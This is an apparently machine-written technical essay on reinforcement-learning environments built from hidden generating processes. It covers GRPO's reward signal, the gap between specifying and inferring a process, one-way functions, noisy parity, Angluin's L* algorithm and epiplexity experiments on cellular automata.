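# Training environments with hidden generating processes: cheap to specify, costly to infer

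## What is cheap, what is costly, and for whom

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act and then making the actions that earned a reward more likely. For a language model, acting mostly means writing text, though it can also mean running code or clicking through a website. The environment is the program that gives the model a task, responds to what the model does and returns a reward. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups in a project with the research group Epoch AI, describe some typical environments. One is a code repository with a bug, where the reward depends on whether the tests pass afterwards. Another is a copy of Airbnb's website, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates.

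An environment with a hidden generating process is usually much smaller. Its designer writes a generator, a piece of code that randomly draws a rule, a program or a set of physical laws. The model sees only what this process produces, such as a sequence of numbers or the outputs for inputs that the model chooses. It must recover the process or predict what the process will produce next. Another piece of code, the verifier, scores the answer, usually using the stored process. Drawing the process takes a computer a fraction of a second, while recovering it can take long reasoning and many experiments.

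### From reward to learning

The usual name for this kind of training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Earlier training from human feedback relied on a reward model, a second network that had learned to imitate people's preferences. *Tulu 3* put a checking function in its place. Training then maximises the average of

v(x, y) − β · KL,

where x is the prompt, y is the model's response and v is the score from the checking function. KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets how heavily the drift counts. Some later systems drop the drift term. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves it out because a model that learns to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway.

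A score alone is not enough to judge whether an attempt was good for that particular task. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) therefore has the model attempt the same task several times, and gives each attempt, or rollout, an "advantage" equal to its reward minus the group's average. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. (Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation.) The update makes the text of the successful rollouts more likely and that of the failed ones less likely. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the decisive step gets the same credit as the filler around it.

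Now suppose all 16 rollouts fail. The average reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the rewards. The advantages are also 0 if all 16 succeed. *DAPO* discards such groups and samples more tasks until the batch is full, so every group in the batch contributes to the update, but the computation used on the discarded groups is still wasted.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the hopeless tasks the "dead zone". On its hard set of problems, plain GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 tries. Even a task that the model can sometimes solve may end up there, because at a 1% success rate a group of 16 contains a success only about 15% of the time. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A hidden process therefore has to be hard to infer but not hopeless for the model in training, and much of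 the work of building an environment goes into getting that difficulty right.

### Three costs

It helps to keep three costs apart, because different parties pay them and at different times.

The designer does most of the work of specifying and running a hidden process once, when writing the generator. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 100 generators with matching verifiers, and each generator can produce a practically unlimited number of task instances. By contrast, Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of one hand-made task at $200 to $2,000, and that of a high-quality replica of a product like Slack at around $300,000.

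Inference takes enough computation and observations to recover the hidden process, or to predict or act as well as if it were known. The solver has to do this again on every rollout.

Checking is the work of scoring a proposed answer, and it also recurs on every rollout. In *DAPO*, each step uses 512 prompts with 16 responses each, or 8,192 answers to score. At one minute per answer, a person would need about 137 hours per step.

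The costs can move independently:

| Task | Specification | Inference, or solving | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a sequence that rises by a random fixed amount | low | low | low |
| Recover a random three-instruction program from its outputs | low | high | low |
| Find one message in a faithful replica of Slack | high | low | low |
| Write a good short story | low | high | high |

Designers of hidden-process environments want the combination in the second row. Training can still be expensive, because the laboratory also pays for the solver's attempts, which can cost far more than designing the environment. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) calculated that 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens on a near-future task, at $15 per million tokens, would cost $480 per training run, or $2,400 if laboratories reuse the task five times. They concluded that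 a laboratory that saves money on tasks wastes compute, and they expected laboratories to move away from procedurally generated tasks for that reason.

Their company, Mechanize, builds hand-crafted environments, so it has an interest in the answer. The arithmetic is sound enough on its assumptions, but the conclusion follows only if a cheap task also teaches less per rollout, and the evidence on that depends on the kind of cheap task. *AutoGym* (2026) reports that when a language model writes tasks in a single pass, models of similar ability can often solve them, however convoluted the wording. Such tasks take little work to specify, and because their difficulty is "largely cosmetic," they also take little work to solve.

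Carefully written generators have done better. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments by hand and trained a small model on them. It outperformed the same model trained on DeepMath-103K, a mathematics collection that took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to assemble. Writing the generators for the 400 environments took substantial expert effort, but producing each further instance took almost none.

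### Wei's asymmetry and this one

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, is a well-known account of why some tasks suit reinforcement learning. It compares the work of solving a task with the work of checking a solution. Wei points out that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

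Wei concludes from this that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and calls this the "verifier's law". Wei defines "easy to verify" by five conditions.

1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking one takes no more than seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The score tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Solutions to the same problem can be ranked, and do not merely pass or fail.

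Wei concedes that most benchmarks don't meet the last condition, but averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples still gives a graded score. "Law" is a strong word for a generalisation from the record of benchmarks. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The narrower claim about training is easier to accept, because it follows from how methods like GRPO use rewards.

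All five conditions concern checking solutions, not where tasks come from. One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons, meets all five but is only one problem. The asymmetry behind hidden-process environments is between making a task and solving it, and a generator can make another task whenever one is needed for training.

The two asymmetries also differ in what makes checking easy. Anyone who knows the rules can check a finished Sudoku. But a guess about a hidden program may reproduce every output seen so far and still fail on the next input, and someone without the program has no quick way to find out. The verifier has the program, so it can run the guess and the program on fresh inputs and count the disagreements. Wei notes that work done beforehand, such as preparing an answer key or a set of test cases, can make a hard check easy. With a hidden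 process, the answer key exists before the task does, because the generator has to sample the process to produce the task. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) uses the same advantage in simulated tool-use tasks, where the verifier scores the agent's actions against knowledge hidden from the agent.

A stored answer makes it much easier to check a response, as BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 difficult web-search questions, illustrates. According to *LakeQA* (2026), its human question-writers started from a known fact and added conditions until that fact was the only answer. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that on these questions the model GLM-4.5, without access to the answers, used about 75 tool calls to find a candidate and 18 to verify one, a ratio of roughly four to one. With the stored answer,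 checking only requires comparing two short phrases.

The designer does not have to be able to solve the task. *ReSyn* (2026) argues that a language model writing training tasks is limited to problems it can solve if it must supply the solutions, but not if it supplies only a rule for checking them. In its experiments, validation accuracy rose faster when rewards came from such rules than from model-written answers.

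Scoring answers against a stored process can still be unfair. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4 continues with 8 if the rule is doubling, but with 7 if the rule is to add 1, then 2, then 3. A verifier that stores the doubling rule will mark 7 wrong, although the evidence supports both rules equally well. A hidden process is identifiable when the available observations can distinguish it from every rival that the verifier would score differently. If the process is not identifiable, Wei's fourth condition fails and the reward depends partly on luck.

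In some fields, checking an answer is harder than posing the task. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how environments are built, contrasts these fields with mathematics and programming, where good new tasks are hard to produce in quantity but answers are easy to check. In creative writing and healthcare, anyone can pose a challenging open-ended task, but checking an answer may require expert knowledge or depend on taste. With a random hidden process, both steps are easy because the process leaves out most of the world. Stojanovski and colleagues say of their own library that fields requiring extensive domain knowledge or creativity are hard to capture with procedural generators.

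### A hidden program in numbers

Suppose each instruction in a toy programming language consists of one of 32 operations and one of 32 arguments. Since 32 is 2^5, each choice takes 5 bits, so an instruction takes 10. The generator makes a program by drawing 10 random bits per instruction, and the environment lets the solver feed inputs to the program and see the outputs.

The crudest way to find the program is to try every candidate. At a million tests a second, the time grows like this:

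| Instructions | Bits to write down | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 2^30, about 1.07 billion | about 18 minutes |
| 4 | 40 | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | about 13 days |
| 5 | 50 | 2^50, about 1.1 quadrillion | about 36 years |

Each added instruction makes the designer's program 10 bits longer and adds one step to its running time, but it multiplies the work of a solver who tries every possible program by 1,024.

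The solver needs evidence as well as computation. If each observation is a yes or a no, k observations have at most 2^k possible outcomes, so telling 2^30 programs apart takes at least 30 observations. Richer observations reduce this number, since a single output that is a large number can carry many bits. Scoring only behaviour also reduces it, because the solver doesn't have to distinguish programs that behave identically, such as "add 1, then add 2" and "add 2, then add 1".

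The figure of thirty questions also assumes that each one splits the remaining candidates exactly in half. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested how close current models come to that in a related game. One copy of a model sees N encyclopedia paragraphs, up to 1,024, and must identify a secret one using exactly log2 N yes-or-no questions, which is ten for the largest set. A second copy, which sees only the secret paragraph, answers. Because there are no spare questions, the questioner cannot recover the information lost to an uneven split. The share of "yes" answers to the opening question ranged from 49% for the best-balanced models to 22%. A question that gets a yes 22% of the time yields about 0.76 bits on average, and at that rate 30 bits would take about 40 questions.

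Errors also compound. For the five leading models together, the chance of winning fitted 0.928 raised to the power of the number of questions, which gives 47% over ten questions and, if the pattern held, about 11% over thirty. Solvers would lose less often in an environment with a stored program, because roughly half of the losses came from wrong answers by the second copy, and running a program avoids that mistake. Most of the other losses came from questions that failed to separate the target from its rivals, and the solver has to choose the questions in either setting.

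A good solver can avoid trying every candidate if every instruction can be undone and the environment shows whole outputs. For a three-instruction program, the solver can run all 2^20 possible choices for the first two instructions forwards on a few inputs, undo each of the 2^10 possible last instructions from the observed outputs, and look for a match between the two sets of results. This takes about a million short runs, or roughly a second, instead of the 18 minutes needed to try every candidate. For four instructions, the same method takes about two seconds instead of 13 days.

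A language model that reasons in text cannot carry out a million runs, so it has to learn more from each experiment. It might feed in 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the output rises by the same amount each time, the most likely explanation is that the program as a whole multiplies by one constant and adds another. Two of the outputs are enough to work out both constants, and a distant input will test the guess. A few observations then replace a very long search. Designers hope to train this skill of noticing structure and choosing the experiment that eliminates a whole family of candidates at once. The skill helps only when a solver can find structure in the process, and cryptographers design one-way functions to prevent this.

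## Theory: why inferring a process can cost more than running it

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a second, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer.

*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) gives the standard definition of a one-way function f. An algorithm must be able to compute f(x) in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. Reversing f must be hard for every polynomial-time algorithm, including randomized ones. When such an algorithm is given f(x) for a random n-bit x, its chance of finding x or any other input with the same output must shrink faster than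 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

An environment's generator takes its random choices from a string of bits, the seed, and everything after that is deterministic, so what the solver sees is a function of the seed. If that function is one-way, the designer needs only one forward run to produce what the solver sees, but no efficient solver can recover the seed from it.

The seed also makes answers easy to check, though some tasks don't need it. If the task is to find any input that gives the observed output, anyone can check an answer by running f on it. But if the question is whether a certain 600-digit number is the product of exactly two primes, a designer who made the number by multiplying two primes knows that it is, while everyone else, as far as anyone knows, would have to factor it. Predictions of a hidden process's next output are similarly hard to check without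 the seed, but a designer who stored the seed can compute that output and compare it with the prediction.

One-way functions are enough to build pseudorandom functions, which are stronger. A seed selects one function from a large family, and no efficient observer without the seed can tell that function's outputs from coin tosses. An environment that hid such a function would be easy to specify and extremely hard to infer, but it would teach nothing because its data would have almost no epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract. Designers therefore don't want the largest possible gap between the difficulty of specifying a process and the difficulty of inferring it.

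### An unproved assumption

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would settle P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly find a solution whenever it can quickly check one. Lance Fortnow's Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

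If P equalled NP, every easily computed function would be easy to reverse. To find an input that gives the observed output, one could ask whether any such input begins with 0, fix the first bit accordingly, and repeat for each remaining bit. A yes answer to any of these questions is easy to check given the input, so P = NP would make the questions easy to answer. One-way functions can therefore exist only if P and NP differ.

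P versus NP was still open at the beginning of December 2026, and Fortnow told readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. A week earlier, Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, had written that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt "not far" (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*). His reason was a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, the version of P ≠ NP for calculations built only from additions and multiplications, which Anthropic published in November. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls that proof the year's most important result in the field so far.

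A training environment needs problems that are hard on random inputs, because those are what its generator produces. One-way functions meet this condition because, by definition, they are hard to reverse when the input is chosen at random. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not establish this kind of hardness. It would show that some problems have hard instances, but those instances might be so rare that a generator would almost never draw one.

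### Too little evidence, or too much computation

A solver can fail because the hidden process is not identifiable, and then no amount of thinking helps. It can also fail because the process is identifiable but takes too much computation to find. In the hidden parity puzzle, a designer can produce either kind of failure by changing one setting.

The designer draws a secret string of n bits. Each observation picks a random set of positions and reports whether the secret has an odd number of 1s there (1) or an even number (0). Take the secret 101, and write s₁, s₂ and s₃ for its bits. The solver might see:

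- positions 1 and 2: odd, so s₁ + s₂ = 1
- positions 2 and 3: odd, so s₂ + s₃ = 1
- positions 1, 2 and 3: even, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

All sums here keep only the remainder after division by 2. Adding the first equation to the third cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. The first two equations alone would not determine the answer, since 101 and 010 both satisfy them. Each independent equation halves the number of candidates, so n of them leave exactly one. Random equations sometimes follow from earlier ones, but a few more than n are nearly always enough.

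This method is Gaussian elimination. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives its running time for m equations in d unknowns as a constant times md². For a 128-bit secret and 128 equations, that is about two million steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly, even though there are 2^128 possible secrets. The number of candidates alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a process is to infer.

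If the environment flips each answer with some probability η, say 10%, the problem becomes learning parity with noise, as defined in *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026). Adding the noise takes the designer one line of code. An answer with 10% noise still carries about 0.53 bits of information, so roughly 2n observations are enough to identify the secret. But elimination stops working, because it adds equations together and their errors accumulate. A sum of 10 equations is right about 55% of the time, and a sum of 64 is useless because it is right almost exactly half the time.

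One way round this is to pick n observations, solve as if none of them had an error, and test the result on the rest. For a 128-bit secret, the chance that all n are clean is 0.9^128, or about one in 720,000, and a computer can make that many attempts. A 512-bit secret requires 384 more random bits from the designer and lowers the chance to about one in 2.7 × 10^23.

In 2003, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a different method that keeps the sums short. It splits the positions into blocks and looks for pairs of observations that match throughout the first block. Adding the two observations in a pair turns that block into zeros. The method repeats this block by block until only a few positions remain. Each surviving equation is a sum of relatively few observations, so its answer is still more likely to be right than wrong, and a majority vote over many such equations reveals the remaining bits.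 Finding enough matches takes a very large number of observations. In 2005, Lyubashevsky reduced that number by generating artificial observations from a smaller set of real ones, but this version takes longer to run.

| Setting and method | Observations | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, Gaussian elimination | about n | about n³ |
| Noise, guessing a clean set | a small multiple of n | 2^O(ηn) |
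| Noise, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman | 2^O(n/log n) | 2^O(n/log n) |
| Noise, Lyubashevsky | n^(1+γ), for a small constant γ | 2^O(n/log log n) |

(The O stands for a constant factor that the formula leaves out.)

None of the methods for noisy parity comes close to polynomial time at a fixed noise rate. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual assumption that, once the secret is long enough, no polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random secret with any constant probability. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), researchers widely conjecture that the problem stays hard for an n-bit secret even when the noise rate is as low as about 1/√n, which is one wrong answer in a hundred for a secret of 10,000 bits.

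The assumption concerns random instances, and for noisy parity some theory supports it. Aggarwal, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*, prove that an algorithm that solves even a small fraction of instances can be turned into one that solves almost all instances of a smaller version, with the length of the secret and the noise rate both divided by the same factor. If the smaller version is hard, the larger one cannot have a sizeable minority of easy instances. Linking the hardness of random instances to that of the worst ones is more difficult. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) describes an earlier result that does so, but only for random instances in which the noise flips nearly half of the answers.

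### What 2026 changed

The bounds in the table remained the best known until at least autumn 2026. In June, *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* listed all three bounds for noisy parity as the best known, and in September, *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* repeated the 2003 and 2005 results. AI laboratories then published several results on related problems.

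In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that solving certain logical formulas takes time exponential in the number of variables. The refutation is an algorithm that could in principle speed up many searches. But Szeider calculated from its parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. Theorists can no longer rely on lower bounds derived from the hypothesis, but the algorithm doesn't make a designer's hidden process any easier to find.

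The November results on lattices are more closely related to noisy parity, because lattice cryptography rests partly on learning with errors, a similar problem that uses remainders modulo a larger number. Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that attacks some versions with extra algebraic structure in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only a little faster than polynomial time. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack needs far more computation than earlier ones at the sizes used in practice. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers and none in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices.

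Basu and Sabin report that AI has not publicly broken any widely used encryption. They also quote Aaronson as "virtually certain" that laboratories are holding back major cryptographic findings. Such a break would do less harm to an environment designer than to a bank. If someone finds a fast algorithm for a family of hidden processes, the designer loses a source of hard tasks but can switch to another.

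### Choosing the questions

So far the solver has had no control over which observations it receives. Letting it choose them can remove the difficulty. In noisy parity, if the noise is independent for each query, the solver can query each bit of a 512-bit secret 15 times and take the majority answer. This takes 7,680 queries and recovers the whole secret about 98% of the time. With random observations, repeatedly guessing which ones are noise-free would take around 10^23 attempts.

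Two well-known results show the same effect for finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time, changing state as it goes, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. In 1978 E. Mark Gold proved that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a list of accepted and rejected strings is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP.

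Gold's theorem concerns the worst-case lists of examples, so it doesn't prove that a random automaton is hard to find from random examples. It also requires the learner to find the smallest automaton, while a verifier that scores behaviour would accept a larger one, or any other program that predicts correctly. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant dropped that requirement in 1994 and showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient learner can reliably predict an automaton's answers from examples alone, whatever kind of program it uses.

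Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L*, avoids the obstacle by letting the learner ask two kinds of questions. In a membership query, the learner submits a string and learns whether the automaton accepts it. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton and receives either confirmation that it is correct or a counterexample, a string on which it is wrong.

Suppose the hidden automaton reads strings of 0s and 1s and accepts those in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three (including zero, so it accepts the empty string). The learner doesn't know this rule. It keeps a table whose rows are beginnings of strings and whose columns are possible endings, and it treats two beginnings as the same state until it finds an ending that the automaton accepts after one but not the other.

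1. The learner asks about the empty string, 0 and 1, and gets yes, yes and no. The beginning 1 behaves differently from the empty string, so the learner gives it a state of its own.
2. To find out where that state leads, it asks about 10 and 11. Both answers are no, so both beginnings seem to stay in the second state.
3. It now has a complete guess, an automaton with two states that accepts exactly the strings without any 1s. It submits the guess and receives the counterexample 111, which the hidden automaton accepts.
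4. It adds 11 and 111 to the table. So far 1 and 11 had looked alike, since the automaton rejects both. But adding another 1 gives 11, a no, in one case and 111, a yes, in the other. They must be different states, and the learner adds the ending "1" as a new column to separate them.
5. It fills in the missing entries with further membership queries and finds three kinds of row:

| Beginning | On its own | Followed by 1 |
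|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no |
| 1 | no | no |
| 11 | no | yes |

Every other beginning in the table matches one of these rows. The beginning 111, for instance, matches the empty string, so a third 1 leads back to the start. The learner submits a three-state automaton, which is correct. The whole run takes 14 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

Each wrong guess reveals at least one new state, so the learner makes at most n − 1 wrong guesses for an automaton with n states. The total work is polynomial in n and in the length of the longest counterexample.

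The learner needs both membership and equivalence queries. For example, an automaton that accepts a single string of 40 bits needs only 42 states, but a learner restricted to membership queries may get a trillion "no" answers before finding that string. A learner can find it with one equivalence query by proposing an automaton that rejects everything, because the accepted string is the only possible counterexample.

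Environments usually offer something like membership queries, since the solver may run experiments. Equivalence queries are rarer, but an environment with a stored automaton can answer them with little computation by running the automaton and the solver's guess side by side and searching the pairs of states for a disagreement. If the environment tests the guess on random strings instead, a guess that rejects everything will agree with the lock on almost all of them, and the solver will earn a high score without having inferred anything.

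### Learning from final answers

Training usually rewards a language model for its final answer and gives no feedback on the steps before it. Using a very small learner, a single artificial neuron, Magen and colleagues prove that this lack of feedback can be a serious handicap. The neuron computes a weighted sum of the bits in a string, appends 1 if the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise, then repeats this on the longer string with the same weights. With the right weights and a suitably prepared input, it can simulate a circuit of s logic gates in about s² steps. Any program that runs in polynomial time can be converted into such a circuit, so the neuron can simulate it too.

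Suppose a learner is given many inputs, each with the last bit the neuron outputs, and must predict that bit for new inputs. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for all choices of weights. The proof uses pseudorandom functions. Each has a small circuit, so some choice of weights makes the neuron compute it. A learner that predicted the function's outputs better than chance could distinguish them from coin tosses, which no polynomial-time algorithm can do. The result holds even if the learner can answer with something other than a neuron, because the proof depends only on its predictions.

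The difficulty disappears when the learner sees every intermediate bit. Each step is then an example of the same neuron's input and output, which puts a linear condition on its weights. Linear programming efficiently finds weights that meet all the conditions. In an experiment with a related kind of neuron, Magen and colleagues recorded the internal values of an image classifier on 4,000 pictures and trained one neuron to reproduce them. The neuron agreed with the classifier on about 99.5% of test pictures. The experiment covers only the easy case, in which every intermediate value is visible, and its traces are far more complete than the worked solutions people write.

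The negative result also applies to rewards. A learner that has the correct final answers can compute the reward for any attempt, so rewards cannot contain more information than the answers. A model trained by reinforcement learning writes its own intermediate steps, but the reward doesn't measure whether they resemble the hidden ones.

However, the theorem only shows that some computations are infeasible to infer, and its examples come from cryptography. A generator that composes a few familiar operations may never produce such a computation, but if it does, the designer might not notice. With yes-or-no answers, half of all rollouts succeed by luck even on a hopeless task. A group of 16 rollouts will then almost always contain both successes and failures, so a filter like *DAPO*'s, which discards groups with identical rewards, will keep it. Training will then use computation to reinforce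 lucky guesses. Longer answers make this problem less likely, and so does showing the solver some intermediate values of the process.

### Is generation easy and analysis hard?

In *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry*, a survey of formal languages, Peyrichou (2026) calls the common slogan "generation is easy and analysis is hard" misleading, although the results so far seem to support it. A formal grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings belong to a language. One can use it to generate strings or to recognise whether a given string belongs. Inferring the grammar from examples is a third task, which specialists widely regard as the hardest.

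Generating a string from a grammar without constraints can take less time than recognising whether a given string belongs to the language, depending on the class of grammar. In the simpler classes, applying rules at random until a string is complete takes time roughly proportional to its length. Recognition also takes linear time for regular languages, the ones that finite automata recognise. For context-free grammars, the kind used for most programming languages, a standard recognition method takes time proportional to the cube of the length. For context-sensitive grammars, no polynomial-time recognition method is known.

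Peyrichou gives a polynomial bound for generation in that last class too, but the argument is doubtful because it assumes that a string of length n takes at most n steps to derive. Context-sensitive rules can replace one symbol with another without lengthening the string, so a derivation can take many more than n steps.

The slogan fails once the generated string has to satisfy a condition. One example is the task of putting a bag of words into an order that a context-free grammar allows. Chris Brew proved in 1992 that a simple version of this task is NP-complete, so it is as hard as finding the 300 friends, though checking a given ordering takes only polynomial time. Martin Kay described a similar combinatorial explosion in 1996. A program that generates sentences from an unordered list of facts may build a version for every subset of a word's modifiers, and ten modifiers have 1,024 subsets.

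Peyrichou describes this as a reversal of the asymmetry, but the two tasks are no longer comparable, because generating under a condition requires searching for an output that meets it, while the recognizer is given that output. It would be useful for environment builders to know which requirements would force the generator to search as well.

The generator starts from the hidden process, so the designer knows a solution exists without searching for one. Making the task solvable for a particular model is harder, and a setting that changes the difficulty gradually helps. In sparse parity, that setting is k, the number of ones in the n-bit secret, and the designer can raise it as the model improves. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise (extended abstract)* gives the running time of simple enumeration as the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. With 100 bits, there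 are 4,950 candidates for k = 2, about 162,000 for k = 3 and about 75 million for k = 5.

Checking that the answer is unique means ruling out every rival process, which can be as hard as solving the task. The check is easy for parity without noise, because the generator can keep adding observations until n of them are linearly independent. For automata, if the designer shows random strings and wants the stored automaton to be the smallest one that fits, confirming this means ruling out every smaller automaton, which is the problem Gold proved hard.

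A designer who knows the automaton can avoid that search by choosing the examples. The 14 strings from the run of L* above, with their answers, fit only one automaton with three states or fewer, because for each pair of states the table contains an ending that separates them. The designer can build such a table directly from the stored automaton. A verifier that scores behaviour can then accept any automaton equivalent to the stored one, as long as the task is to find the smallest automaton that fits.

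The generator can meet other requirements by trial and error. If one random draw in a hundred meets a condition and the condition is easy to test, the generator needs about a hundred draws per task, which still takes little compute. If only one draw in a trillion meets it, generating a task becomes a hard search problem too.

Trial and error is a poor way to find natural processes, because nobody has a precise test for whether a process resembles one that a person would meet outside the environment. Text generated at random from a grammar obeys every rule, but Peyrichou calls it "fundamentally useless". Language models produce natural-looking text with little computation per word, but only after training on enormous amounts of human writing. Peyrichou describes this as moving the work of analysis to an earlier stage. A designer who asks a language model to propose realistic processes benefits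 from that earlier work, but the proposals can be only as realistic as what the model learned from it.

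## Small-scale experiments: when a hard inference teaches something

Pseudorandom functions show that a task can be hard to infer and still not be worth training on. Designers need to distinguish data that is hard because it looks random from data that is hard because it contains a lot of structure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure the difference and tests it on small neural networks.

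### Measuring structure

Suppose someone has to transmit a data set X in as few bits as possible. They can first send a program P that assigns a probability to every possible data set, and then send whatever information is needed to pick out X. A better program shortens the second part but may itself be longer. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises the expected total,

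|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the data sets that the process can produce. The two parts of this best description give the two measures:

- epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|
- time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity is the structure that a learner with time T can use, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to it. A million coin tosses have an entropy of about a million bits but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. A million alternating 0s and 1s have almost no entropy and almost no epiplexity.

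The time limit matters most for pseudorandom data. Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. A learner with unlimited time could find the seed, and would then need only those 256 bits and the generator's code to describe the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time learner cannot do anything similar. If the generator turns k bits into n bits,

n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c and S ≤ c + nε,

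where c is a constant and ε is the best advantage that any efficient test has in telling the output from coin tosses. For a secure generator, ε shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k. The learner therefore faces almost n bits of noise and practically no structure, even though a short program produced all of it. (The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which is equivalent to assuming one-way functions.)

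Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimated both quantities by training networks. The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit per token to 0.5 over a million tokens, the area is 250,000 bits. If the loss never falls, or falls to its minimum almost at once, the area is close to zero. A more rigorous method trains a second network on the first one's outputs and takes 2 to 10 times as long. It usually gives lower estimates but ranks data sets similarly.

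### Three rules of equal length

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule. Finzi and colleagues gave networks a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. They compared three rules:

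| Rule | A cell's next value | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the opposite of its left neighbour | low | low |
| 30 | its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | low | high |
| 54 | its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | high | medium |

The designer does the same work for all three rules. Under rule 15, the 48 reversals cancel out and the pattern moves 48 places to the right, which the networks learned quickly. Under rule 30, the loss did not fall. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and the loss kept falling slowly as the networks received more compute. Rules 30 and 54 differ only in which of the three cells supplies the value to be flipped, so a designer cannot tell from the code how much there is to learn.

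### Strategies that the generator never used

The networks saw the whole starting row in that experiment. In another, Finzi and colleagues hid the first h cells of the starting row, with h from 0 to 5. They ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells, which the networks could learn, and the network had to predict the final row one cell at a time.

With five cells concealed, 32 starting rows are consistent with the visible cells. Each cell of the final row rules out some of these candidates, until only one remains and the network can predict the rest of the row. Because the concealed cells are random, even a perfect predictor incurs a loss of about h bits along the way, where h is the number of concealed cells. The networks reached that minimum, but the compute they needed grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if they were testing all 2^h candidates. Measured epiplexity also rose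 with h. The generator, by contrast, only runs the rule once and deletes a few cells.

A larger h would not necessarily teach more. Past some value of h, a learner with a fixed budget would be unable to test all the candidates, and the data would look like noise to it.

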